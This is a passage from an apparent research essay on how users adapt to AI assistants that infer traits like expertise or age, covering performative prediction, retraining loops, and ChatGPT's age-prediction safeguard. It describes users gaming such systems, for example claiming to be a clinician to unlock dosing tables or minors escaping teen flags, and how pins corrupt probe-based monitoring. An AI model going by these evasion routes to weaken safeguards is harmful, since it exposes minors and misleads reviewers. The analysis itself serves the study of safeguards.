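Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, tested whether people respond well to a rule when they know exactly what it is. They asked 100 Americans to advise a relative applying to college. An AI system would score the application on either two or four features, such as the résumé and the interview, and a bar chart showed each feature's weight. Participants had ten hours of preparation to divide between the features.

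Each hour an applicant spent on a feature raised it by 5 points for the first four hours, 2.5 points for the next four and 1 point after that. An applicant who has spent four hours on the interview can use the next hour to gain 2.5 more interview points or 5 points on a feature they haven't worked on. Continuing with the interview is worthwhile only if it has more than twice the weight of the other feature.

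| Features | Weights | Participants | Found a best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Similar | 27 | 21 |
| Four | Similar | 25 | 14 |
| Two | Unequal | 24 | 5 |
| Four | Unequal | 24 | 1 |

When the weights were unequal, most people spent too little time on the feature that mattered most. With four features, the best plan was to spend eight hours on the interview and the remaining two on the résumé and cover letter. On average, participants spent about four hours too few on the interview, and 18 of the 24 spent time on a LinkedIn profile, which should have received none.

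When the weights were similar, some people made a different mistake and spent too long on the résumé, which had started with a lower score. Someone looking at a profile display might similarly work on whichever entry looks worst and ignore the one that affects the answer.

The participants had little reason to find the best plan, because Ebrahimi and colleagues paid them for their time rather than their results. Some of the suboptimal plans may also have been nearly as good. More importantly, participants made one plan and got no feedback, so the experiment is a better guide to what people would do with a written explanation of a rule than with a live display.

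People did get practice, as well as money, in a large field experiment in Kenya. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, installed an app on the phones of 1,557 people in and around Nairobi. It recorded how they used their phones, including calls, texts and location, much as Kenyan lending apps do to decide who gets a loan. In some weeks the team rewarded no particular behaviour, which showed how each person normally used their phone. In other weeks the team paid people to change one behaviour, for example 3 shillings for each text sent.

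Participants responded most to incentives for the behavior that was easiest to change. For each extra US cent they were paid per text, they sent about 25 more texts that week. For each extra cent they were paid per person called during working hours, they called only 0.5 more people. Changing a message to an assistant is probably closer to sending a text, since it takes a few seconds and needs nobody else's cooperation.

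Björkegren and colleagues describe these responses with a simple model. If the effort of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change, a person moves it from its normal level $x$ to

$$x' = x + \gamma\,\frac{\beta}{\alpha}$$

Here $\beta$ is the reward for each unit of the behaviour, $\alpha$ is how hard that behaviour is to change, and $\gamma$ is the person's gaming ability. If everyone had the same $\gamma$, they would all shift their behaviour by the same amount, and an operator could subtract it. Gaming makes predictions worse when some people are better at it than others, because a high score may then reflect either how a person normally behaves or how well they game the system.

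Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than someone at the 10th. Participants who said they had advanced technical skills had only about a 10 percent advantage over the rest, so most of the variation had other causes, one of which may be free time.

In the last stage, the team offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. They also varied how much participants knew about the rule. Disclosing it made standard prediction models perform 23 percent worse on average. For models built to allow for gaming, the loss was about 8 percent. (The team has since revised the paper as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026), and these figures come from the earlier version.)

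The Kenyan results are the best evidence that ordinary people can game a classifier well enough to damage it. But the researchers had openly invited participants to do so and paid them for succeeding. They had also held focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each behaviour, and discussed such methods with every participant at the start. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of how well people can game a classifier, with some coaching, than of how willing they are to try. Some of the predictions were also poor to begin with. For example, phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in people's incomes.

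Users may not need much skill of their own to game an assistant. In the captioning experiment, workers who expected ChatGPT to judge them pasted text twice as often, and some admitted to using AI tools. A user who wants to seem better educated could similarly have another chatbot rewrite the message, which would remove the typos and probably many cues the user had never thought about.

### What people want from it

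Participants in the music study gave many reasons for trying to influence the platforms they used, and several wanted the algorithm to model them more accurately. One hated a Blink-182 song that came up in the experiment but gave it a like anyway, because they loved the band and wanted more punk. The like misrepresented their opinion of the song but gave the system a more accurate picture of their taste, so it counts as correction under the definitions used here. An operator who somehow learned that the listener hated the song might easily mistake the like for gaming.

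Others wanted to be harder to predict. One person said they click "like" on YouTube videos they dislike, and leave the room while something they don't enjoy is playing, to be "purposefully unpredictable" and get a more varied feed. This is gaming, because it makes the system's estimate of them less accurate in the hope of better recommendations, though it is hard to see whom it harms. Several people only wanted to keep a friend's taste in music or a single embarrassing search from affecting what they saw later, so they used private browsing or separate accounts.

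Incentives are mostly aligned in recommendations of this kind, so it isn't surprising that many of these people were trying to help. People are less cooperative when money depends on the result. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a follow-up survey. They apparently wanted to look poorer, since governments often use such possessions to decide who gets benefits.

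The same paper mentions a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the five most common reasons for saving money in a digital account. This may not be gaming, since people with savings could well be safer borrowers.

Another possible motive is pride, which might discourage users from correcting their profiles. One participant in the TalkTuner study remarked that someone with a low socioeconomic status might find it uncomfortable to set the entry to "low" by hand. Such a user might leave a flattering mistake alone, even if it brought recommendations they couldn't afford. The profile would then be wrong even though the user had done nothing to mislead the assistant. On the other hand, ten participants said their trust in the chatbot depended on how accurately it had profiled them, which gives people some reason to want an accurate profile for its own sake.

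### Saying less

Some people hold things back when they know they are being watched. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 245 people and interviewed 36 in Korea who share an account for ChatGPT or a similar assistant, usually with family, friends or colleagues. Most such accounts keep everyone's conversations in one list, so anyone who logs in can read what the others have asked. Thirty of the 36 interviewees admitted to having looked at other people's conversations.

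Knowing that others could see their chats, some people censored themselves before they wrote. One said that because the others could see every detail, "I find myself trying to use more formal, polite language". Another wanted to ask the chatbot to tell their fortune from a birth date, but was reluctant to enter anything so personal. Others wrote what they wanted and then deleted it, or kept a separate free account for private questions.

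A few people instead wrote for their audience. One interviewee, who practised English with the chatbot, sometimes adjusted the wording so their English would look a bit better to the others. Another rather hoped people would read the conversations and learn something from them.

These people feared, or hoped for, the opinion of other people, so their behavior doesn't show that they would react the same way to being classified by the assistant. Some interviewees preferred to share an account with strangers because strangers' opinions mattered less to them. If being classified by a machine matters even less, a display that only its user can see might cause little self-censorship. But five of TalkTuner's participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them.

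Whatever the reason for it, self-censorship changes the information the assistant has about a user. A user who writes more formally to impress a colleague may also unintentionally look better educated to the assistant. A user who leaves out personal details will probably get a vaguer profile and less useful advice. This is neither gaming nor correction, since the user isn't trying to change the estimate and may well get worse treatment as a result.

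Some users also learned from other people's prompts how to present themselves. One interviewee noticed that a mathematician on the same account began conversations by stating his field and interests. The interviewee then did the same, introducing themselves as a student of interface design so that the assistant would tailor its answers. This introduction was honest, but a user could just as easily copy a false one that had got someone else good answers.

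Song and colleagues did not measure how common self-censorship was, and they had no comparison group of people with their own accounts. They recruited partly through personal contacts, and they note that Korea's relatively collectivist culture may have affected the results. Still, their findings raise a practical problem for profile displays, which could show a person's apparent wealth and education to everyone who logs in to a shared account. That exposure might give some users a stronger reason to change how they write than anything the assistant does with the information.

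## What happens when the system learns from users who have adapted

Companies regularly retrain their models on recent data. If users have changed their writing to influence an assistant, the next version may learn from those conversations. It will then treat people differently, some users will adapt again, and a later version will learn from their new conversations.

Users' adaptation changes the system only if the company updates it with data from their conversations. The company might train the language model on the conversations, retrain the probes behind a profile display, or recalibrate a threshold so that an access rule keeps refusing the same share of users. If it does none of these, adaptation affects only the answers that users get, and a theory in which users respond once to a fixed rule is enough to explain it.

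The loop doesn't require stored profiles. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that trains a model directly on how users respond to its earlier answers, without labels or explicit profiles. In tests with simulated users, the model adapted after a few updates. Someone who poses as an expert and keeps asking an expert's follow-up questions could influence such a model even if no one labels them an expert.

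No one seems to have published an experiment that follows an assistant's user model through several rounds of this process. Researchers know about it mostly from mathematical models of prediction in general.

### Data that depend on the model

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

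Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. In performative prediction, they come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ that depends on the deployed model. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, such as the weights of a probe. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that result from its own deployment:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

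Each $z$ is one data point, such as a message together with its author's true level of expertise, and $\ell$ measures how wrong the model is about it. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has caused returns the same model:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

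A test for stability compares all models on the data that the deployed model caused, while a test for optimality compares each model on the data that it would cause itself.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with biased coins. Each coin carries a mark $X$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$. The true probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, where $\mu$ is how much the mark reveals about the coin and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly the prediction influences the toss.

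Let $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.2. A model trained before anyone had made predictions would learn $\theta = 0.2$. Once the company deploys it, the coins change, and retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. The optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.333. For coins marked $+1$, the three models compare as follows:

| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
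|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right, but the optimal model has a smaller error because it exaggerates, which makes the coins more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, call this "steering" and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they are. An assistant could conceivably steer its users too. If it gives beginners' explanations to everyone it classifies as a beginner, some of them will keep asking beginners' questions.

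### When retraining settles down

Predictions about coins reinforce themselves, whereas gaming usually works against the prediction. Suppose an assistant treats formal writing as a sign of expertise and gives it a weight of $\theta$. The right weight is 0.8 if nobody is trying to influence the assistant. But novices copy the formal style, and the higher the weight, the more of them do so, which makes formal writing a worse guide. If the company can find out each user's true expertise from another source, retraining produces

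$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.8 - k\,\theta_t$$

where $k$ measures how strongly the copying weakens the cue.

| Version | Weight if $k = 0.5$ | Weight if $k = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.39 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 1.27 |
| Later versions | settle near 0.533 | swing ever wider |

With $k = 0.5$, each version overcorrects by half as much as the one before. With $k = 1.2$, a stable weight exists at about 0.364, but each retraining leaves the weight a fifth further from it than the last. A negative weight would treat formal writing as a sign of a novice. If the company set a floor of zero, the weight would alternate between 0.8 and 0. Novices would drop the formal style whenever it stopped helping them, so the cue would become reliable again and the next version would go back to using it.

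Perdomo and colleagues proved a general condition for convergence. Retraining leads to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data respond to the model. If two models differ by a distance $d$, the data they cause differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, where the difference between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points must move to turn one set into the other. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss. The greater it is, the less a change in slope can move the best-fitting model.

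Under these limits, two models that differ by $d$ lead to data that differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. This changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$, so the two retrained models differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, every round brings the models closer together. In the formal-writing example, $k$ corresponds to this ratio. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any one of the conditions is missing.

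An operator can sometimes make retraining converge even when users respond strongly. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a process of the same form as the formal-writing example and adds a penalty $\delta$ on large predictions, which turns the rule into

$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{0.8 - k\,\theta_t}{1+\delta}$$

This process settles whenever $k$ is below $1+\delta$. With $k = 1.2$ and a penalty of 0.5, the weight approaches 0.296, which is below the stable weight of 0.364, so the assistant underuses a cue that still has some value.

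Hardt also shows that two rounds of retraining are enough to work out how strong the feedback is. In the example with $k = 0.5$, the weight first fell by 0.4 and then rose by 0.2. Each change is −0.5 times the last, so the company could calculate the stable weight of 0.533 and deploy it immediately. The calculation assumes that $k$ stays the same, which is doubtful while users are still using a new display to learn which cues work.

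The condition also loosens if the model doesn't affect some of the data. Lee and Zrnic (2026) show in *Partially Performative Prediction* that if this share is $\alpha$, the condition becomes $\varepsilon < \gamma/((1-\alpha)\beta)$. With $k = 1.2$, retraining would settle if more than a sixth of the conversations came from people who never adapt, such as users who don't look at the display.

Mixing old conversations into the training data would also stabilise the weight, but people wrote differently in those conversations. If they made up half of the data, the weight would settle at 0.5, although the best weight for current users would then be only 0.2.

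### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

Stability can also stop a company from improving its model. In the earlier medical example, clinicians score above 0.5 and users can raise their scores by up to 0.2. Suppose the company starts with a threshold of 0.5, learns everyone's true profession afterwards, and raises the threshold by 0.01 whenever this would have reduced the errors in its latest data.

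At first, laypeople who naturally score between 0.3 and 0.5 all present a score of exactly 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.51 looks like a clear improvement, since it would have refused all of them and very few clinicians. But they then raise their scores to 0.51, so the company raises the threshold again. By the time it reaches 0.6, there are as many clinicians as laypeople at the threshold, and a further increase no longer looks worthwhile. Retraining stops there, with 10 percent of all users wrongly admitted.

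A company that anticipated these responses would choose a threshold of 0.7 and make no errors. Retraining would never lead a company from 0.6 to 0.7, because no other threshold looks better on the data collected at 0.6. Clinicians might prefer 0.6, since a threshold of 0.7 would take them more effort.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond weakly and the loss isn't very sensitive to changes in the data. In other cases, a stable model can be the worst one available, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, show with a model that has a single parameter. Every data point equals $\varepsilon\theta$, and the loss is $-\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$, which gives

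$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \left(\frac{\gamma}{2} - \varepsilon\beta\right)\theta^2$$

The only stable value is zero. If $\varepsilon$ lies between $\gamma/(2\beta)$ and $\gamma/\beta$, the convergence condition holds, so retraining reliably converges to zero. But the bracketed term is then negative, so zero has the highest risk of any value.

The company would have trouble noticing this. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a single model's data is enough to confirm stability, but confirming optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data it would cause. High accuracy isn't much reassurance either. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate predictions are always achievable, however people respond to them, but are often undesirable.

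Trying out another model on real users provides new data, but the results can mislead. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that draft e-mails. Both succeed with 90 percent of routine requests, but the new model succeeds with 70 percent of difficult ones and the old model with only 30 percent. The new model's first drafts are so good that most users give it something difficult next. Its success rate over two rounds is therefore 81 percent, compared with 87 percent for the old model.

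A live comparison based on success rates would therefore favour the worse model. A company that tested a profile display this way could make the same mistake, because users who had corrected their profiles might bring harder questions and fail more often, even though the display had helped them.

### Thresholds and randomly chosen models

The convergence condition requires small changes in the model to cause only small changes in the data. A threshold can break it. Suppose users share the tip that starting a message with "As a clinician" unlocks dosing tables. While the phrase has just enough weight to work, thousands of laypeople use it, and it stops indicating expertise. Retraining then lowers its weight to just below the threshold, and the laypeople all stop using it at once. Soon the phrase is used mostly by clinicians, so the next version gives it more weight and the tip works again.

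Perdomo and colleagues give a simple example of this problem. A model predicts a value between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the prediction alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no prediction is stable. Outcomes can also change abruptly at a cutoff in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite a study of Wisconsin schools, where students' chances of graduating jumped at the cutoff that schools used to decide who received extra support.

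Strong responses can make a stable model hard to find even without a threshold. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is slightly above 1. This is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows a fast method. The result holds even for a squared loss and data that respond linearly.

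The result concerns the worst case among models with many parameters, so it doesn't rule out easy cases. For example, the stable value of the single weight on formal writing can be found with one line of algebra. Anagnostides and colleagues also warn that a penalty heavy enough to force convergence can eliminate the meaningful stable points, which is a reason to be cautious about Hardt's remedy.

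Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the operator use several models. The operator trains each new version on all the data collected so far, not just the latest, and eventually picks a past version at random for each prediction. They prove that this mixture approaches stability however people respond, provided the training method is a "no-regret" algorithm. The average loss of such an algorithm approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

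In the example with no stable prediction, training on all past data gives 1, 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43 and so on, approaching the optimum of 0.5. Such a good result is not guaranteed, since a stable solution can still have the highest possible risk. Randomisation would also be confusing in an assistant with a profile display, because two people could send identical messages and see different profiles without being able to tell why.

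Finding a good mixture can take a great many deployments. A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), reduces the number to roughly $d\log(1/\tau)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\tau$ is the tolerated error. When $\tau$ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case.

A linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B has about 3,000 weights, so the bound would still be thousands of deployments. Farina and Perdomo imagine a large platform that can manage only a few dozen a year. Their guarantees also assume a convex loss, meaning one where training can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. This is true of a linear probe but not of a whole language model.

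### When users copy one another

Users also learn tricks from each other, and successful tricks spread. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (Couto, Barsotti and Santos, 2025) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that do better than average become more common. In the model, lenders choose between a moderate and a strict threshold. Qualified applicants choose whether to put extra effort into their applications, and unqualified applicants choose between faking and real improvement. A loan adds 50 to an applicant's payoff, while faking subtracts 1 and extra effort or improvement subtracts 5.

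In the basic version, moderate lenders can't detect faking. Strict lenders reject fakers, but they also reject qualified people who have made no extra effort. If half of the applicants are qualified, all lenders end up strict, all qualified applicants pay for the extra effort, and all unqualified ones fake without success. (They keep faking only because the model doesn't let them do nothing.)

A second outcome becomes possible if 85 percent of applicants are qualified. Lenders can then stay moderate, which spares qualified people the effort but lets every faker through. If the profit on each good loan is fairly high, 30 percent of starting points lead to this outcome when lenders and applicants adapt equally fast, and 52 percent do when lenders adapt five times as fast.

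Faster retraining makes successful gaming more likely in this model, probably because lenders that retrain quickly see how many qualified people they are turning away and relax their threshold before those people have adapted to it. Couto and colleagues note that in an earlier model with only one institution, faster updates reduced the risk for both sides, so it would be premature to advise companies to retrain slowly.

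The outcome improves if strict lenders tell rejected applicants how to qualify. From most starting points, unqualified applicants then actually improve, though qualified ones still make the extra effort. Other starting points lead to cycles in which moderate thresholds encourage faking, lenders respond by becoming stricter, this leads applicants to improve, and lenders relax again. An assistant that rewarded expertise might go through something similar, but one that restricted access by age could not, because teenagers can't make themselves older.

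Copying doesn't always help people game a system, because a trick that works for one person may not work for another. A sentence that gets one user past a threshold, for example, may not be enough for another who writes less formally. Couto and colleagues cite earlier work in which the more people imitated others instead of working out their own best response, the less classification suffered.

### Pins as training labels

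Unlike the company in the formal-writing example, developers of assistants rarely know which users are really experts. Pinned profiles look like a convenient substitute for this knowledge because users fill them in themselves.

Suppose a medical assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are clinicians. All the clinicians pin "clinician", and so do 90 of the 900 laypeople, who want the dosing tables. Nearly half of the 190 people with that label are then laypeople. A probe trained on these labels would learn to associate ordinary lay writing with clinicians, and the assistant might then release the tables to laypeople who had pinned nothing. Testing the probe on other users' pins wouldn't reveal the problem, because those pins would include similar false labels, which the test would count as correct.

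False labels also reverse the feedback. When the company knows users' true expertise, novices who copy a cue make it less predictive, and the next version relies on it less. But when a layperson writes "As a clinician" and also pins "clinician", the message and label match, so retraining strengthens the cue. Each version then reinforces the last, as in the coin example, and gaming becomes easier.

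Even honest pins can bias the training data. People mostly pin an entry when it is wrong, so a training set of only pins would contain too many users whose writing misleads the probe. If the company labeled everyone else with the assistant's own estimates, every mistake that a user had overlooked or ignored would become a training label.

A trial on existing users may not reveal how a retrained system will work for new ones. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study this problem when both groups react to the predictions. In the worst case, the reactions of people in the sample confirm the model's predictions, while those of the wider population contradict them.

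Pins are much safer as labels for entries that users want the assistant to get right, such as gender. A few would still be false, including those of people who switched the entry to compare two answers and forgot to switch it back.

### Adaptation that does no harm

Many changes in users' behaviour leave the training data as good as before, or better. Someone who mentions her job to correct a wrong estimate makes the conversation a more reliable example of how people in that job write. A patient who learns medical terms by studying her condition doesn't make the data worse, because her knowledge has changed along with her writing. If everyone began to write more formally by the same amount, retraining would only have to adjust the baseline.

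It also matters little if some kinds of message become more common. Suppose people who write formally start using the assistant twice as often, experts and novices alike. A formal message is then just as good a sign of expertise as before. Hardt proved that such changes, however large, have no effect on retraining if the model is flexible enough to fit each kind of message separately. A linear probe lacks that flexibility, so its fit is a compromise between different kinds of message. Retraining would shift it towards whichever kind had become more common, even if nobody had tried to mislead it.

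## Effects on safeguards and on human oversight

Telling users what a system has inferred about them can weaken a safeguard that relies on the inference, because some will change how they appear, but it can also improve the safeguard by letting people who were classified wrongly object. ChatGPT's age prediction, a prominent example already in use, tells users enough for both to happen.

### How ChatGPT predicts a user's age

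In January 2026, OpenAI began to roll out age prediction, which uses a model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses the account's age, the times of day when its owner is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics the user talks about. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the safer version of ChatGPT.

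Since August 2026 that version has been ChatGPT for Teens. It limits content such as graphic violence, romantic roleplay and advice that promotes unhealthy dieting, and it steers homework requests towards tutoring. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users go into it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18. The estimate can overrule the date of birth a user gave at sign-up.

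When OpenAI moves an account from the adult version to the teen version, the user gets an e-mail and a prompt to verify their age. The account settings also show an age category, which the user can't edit. OpenAI lists the kinds of signals it uses but doesn't promise in its notice to explain which of them led to a particular result.

An adult who objects to being classified as a teenager has to provide evidence of age. Persona, an outside company that checks identities, asks for a live selfie or a government document, and in Italy sometimes for both. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting that account's age. This makes an appeal much closer to verifiable disclosure than to an unverifiable claim. But a selfie check can be wrong, and no later prediction will correct the mistake.

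Appeals mostly reveal adults wrongly placed in the teen version, because minors wrongly placed in the adult version usually have no reason to complain. OpenAI also doesn't offer the verification option to accounts it already treats as adult. A company that refined its model mainly on successful appeals would train it to stop flagging adults who look young, and the model could then miss more minors who look the same.

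### What is known about its errors

OpenAI had published no error rates for its age-classification system by August 2026, as Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The one figure to reach the press comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that the system at times took minors for adults in about 12 percent of cases. The Decoder's article puts the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week, so that error rate would affect roughly 12 million of them. It gives no rate for adults taken for minors.

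Some adults seem to prefer putting up with a wrong classification to verifying their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who ended up in the teen version, and quotes several people who objected more to verification than to the mistake. One called it a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to cancel their subscription if asked for one. These are a few comments from Reddit, so they can't show how many adults refuse to verify.

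Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* tested the opposite error, in which a teenager is treated as an adult. Its testers registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and wrote as young teenagers, sending about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, middle-school homework and similar topics. None of the accounts moved to the teen version, even after the testers said they were 13. ChatGPT had clearly processed the stated age, because one of its replies said, "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing" (quoted in Fowler, 2026, *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*).

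The system may give a lot of weight to the registered age, or it may need more than a week of use. The system may also have been right, since the testers were presumably adults pretending to be children. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations, and they included too few accounts to estimate an error rate.

*Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) found a similar gap between recognising a child and acting on it when it audited ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity, whose policies generally bar children under 13. In 720 of its 1,050 experiments, a script wrote as a child aged between 5 and 11 and asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. The chatbots guessed an age under 13 in 93 percent of cases when a single message had stated or directly implied the age, and in 42 percent after six messages that only hinted at it. With hints alone, they guessed correctly in ten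 of 15 cases at age 5 but only one of 15 at age 11. None of the chatbots blocked anyone. The researchers used them without logging in, so the audit did not test OpenAI's account-level age prediction.

Both studies show that the age estimate in a conversation can be separate from the one that controls access. A profile display based on the language model's activations might have shown "child" on an account that the safeguard treated as an adult's. Common Sense Media warns that even without a display, parents could mistake a reply suited to a 13-year-old for a sign that the teen protections are on.

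The protections can also fail on accounts correctly placed in the teen version. Common Sense Media used accounts registered to 13-year-olds to send 201 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to warrant a crisis resource. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 33 percent before the August launch to 23 percent after it, although the share that encouraged the user to involve a trusted adult rose from 87 to 94 percent. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the new teen version isn't necessarily responsible. Even a perfect age predictor would have made no difference, because these accounts had already declared a teenager's age.

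### Visible flags in a million accounts

Visible flags can make a safeguard look more accurate while it protects fewer people. In an invented example, a service has a million accounts, 10 percent of which belong to minors. Its age predictor flags 90 percent of the minors and 5 percent of the adults. At first the flags are hidden and nobody can appeal. When the service makes the flags visible, a fifth of the flagged minors find a way back to the adult version, and four fifths of the flagged adults verify their age.

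| | Hidden flags | Visible flags |
|---|---|---|
| Minors in the teen version | 90,000 | 72,000 |
| Adults in the teen version | 45,000 | 9,000 |
| Minors in the adult version | 10,000 | 28,000 |
| Share of minors caught | 90% | 72% |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 89% |

The share of flags that are correct rises whenever flagged adults escape the flag at a higher rate than flagged minors, so it is a poor measure of how many minors remain protected. If three fifths of the flagged minors had escaped, the service would have caught only 36 percent of all minors, but 80 percent of its flags would have been correct, a higher share than when the flags were hidden.

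Whether the change is worth making depends on how the operator weighs the two errors. Showing users their classification frees 36,000 adults from restrictions but exposes 18,000 minors, so it does more harm than good if exposing one minor is more than twice as bad as restricting one adult. The balance gets worse if many adults refuse to verify their age with a selfie. If only two fifths of the restricted adults did so, the service would free 18,000 adults, one for each minor exposed, and 73 percent of its flags would be correct.

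The fraction of minors who escape matters most here, and it is purely an assumption. It would probably be far lower where an appeal requires an identity document than where users can set their own label to "adult". Where the law requires users to verify their age before they continue, OpenAI relies much less on age prediction.

### What a reviewer can learn from a profile

People sometimes review conversations that an automated system has flagged. According to Engadget, OpenAI employees review flagged content before the company alerts a parent. A reviewer who could also see the user's profile might treat it as evidence about who was typing. Once users know about the profile and can influence it, part of what the reviewer sees reflects how users want to be classified.

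In the example, before the flags become visible, adults are 9.5 times as likely as minors to have no flag (95 percent compared with 10), so a missing flag is good evidence that the user is an adult. Afterward, it is weaker evidence, because adults are only about 3.5 times as likely to have no flag (99 percent compared with 28). A flag becomes stronger evidence that the user is a minor, because minors are now 72 times as likely as adults to have one, up from 18 times. A reviewer should therefore trust a "minor" classification more than before and an "adult" classification less.

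This understates the problem, because reviewers don't pick accounts at random. Suppose they check unflagged accounts that ask for adult content, and that a tenth of ordinary adults and minors do so. With hidden flags, about 1 percent of the accounts they check belong to minors. If flags are visible and every minor who evades one does so to get this content, the figure rises to 18 percent. The profile still labels all of these accounts "adult", so it is least reliable in the conversations where reviewers most need it.

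A profile can still be informative when some of its entries are false. In the earlier example of pinned professions, a "clinician" pin raised the probability that the user was a clinician from 10 to 53 percent. That is still a poor basis for assuming that a worrying question about doses came from a clinician.

Regulators may face a similar difficulty. US children's privacy law applies to a general service if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13, and *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* argues that a disclosure in a chat can provide such knowledge. A stored estimate of "child" could strengthen the case against a company that did nothing, but if the child had changed the entry to "adult", that might help the company argue that it didn't know.

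### How pinning interferes with measurement

Researchers and safety teams could use probes to monitor what a model infers about its users. Pins of the kind that TalkTuner offered would interfere with this, because they alter the same activations that the probes read. A pin adds $Nv$ to the activations $h$, so a probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ gives the score

$$w \cdot (h + Nv) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + N\,(w \cdot v)$$

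The first part on the right is the model's own inference and the second is the user's setting. The probe reports only their sum.

The neutral message scored +2.75 on gender, a 94 percent probability of "male". If pinning "female" subtracts 8, the score becomes −5.25, or 0.5 percent. If the user then mentions being a dad of three, which raised the score by about 2.75 in the single-edit experiment, the probability of "male" rises only to 8 percent. Anyone watching the label would see "female" throughout and would not notice that the user had said something that contradicts it.

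TalkTuner added its vector at ten layers, and each later layer transforms what it receives, so an overseer has no fixed amount to subtract from the probe's score to recover the original. Subtraction would work if the pin acted only at the layer that the probe reads, because the amount added there would be known.

Rerunning the conversation through the model without the pin gives a cleaner reading of the user, at least for the first message. By the second message, the transcript includes an answer written for the pinned profile and the user's response to it. If the father from the earlier example pins "child" and gets an explanation of fractions written for a child, a model that rereads the exchange may well infer from the text alone that the user is a child.

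The interference becomes a safety problem if an access rule depends on the same activations. A user who pinned "adult" would then pass the age check, so the safeguard would be no stronger than asking people their age. ChatGPT's age category avoids this because users can't edit it.

### Users as auditors

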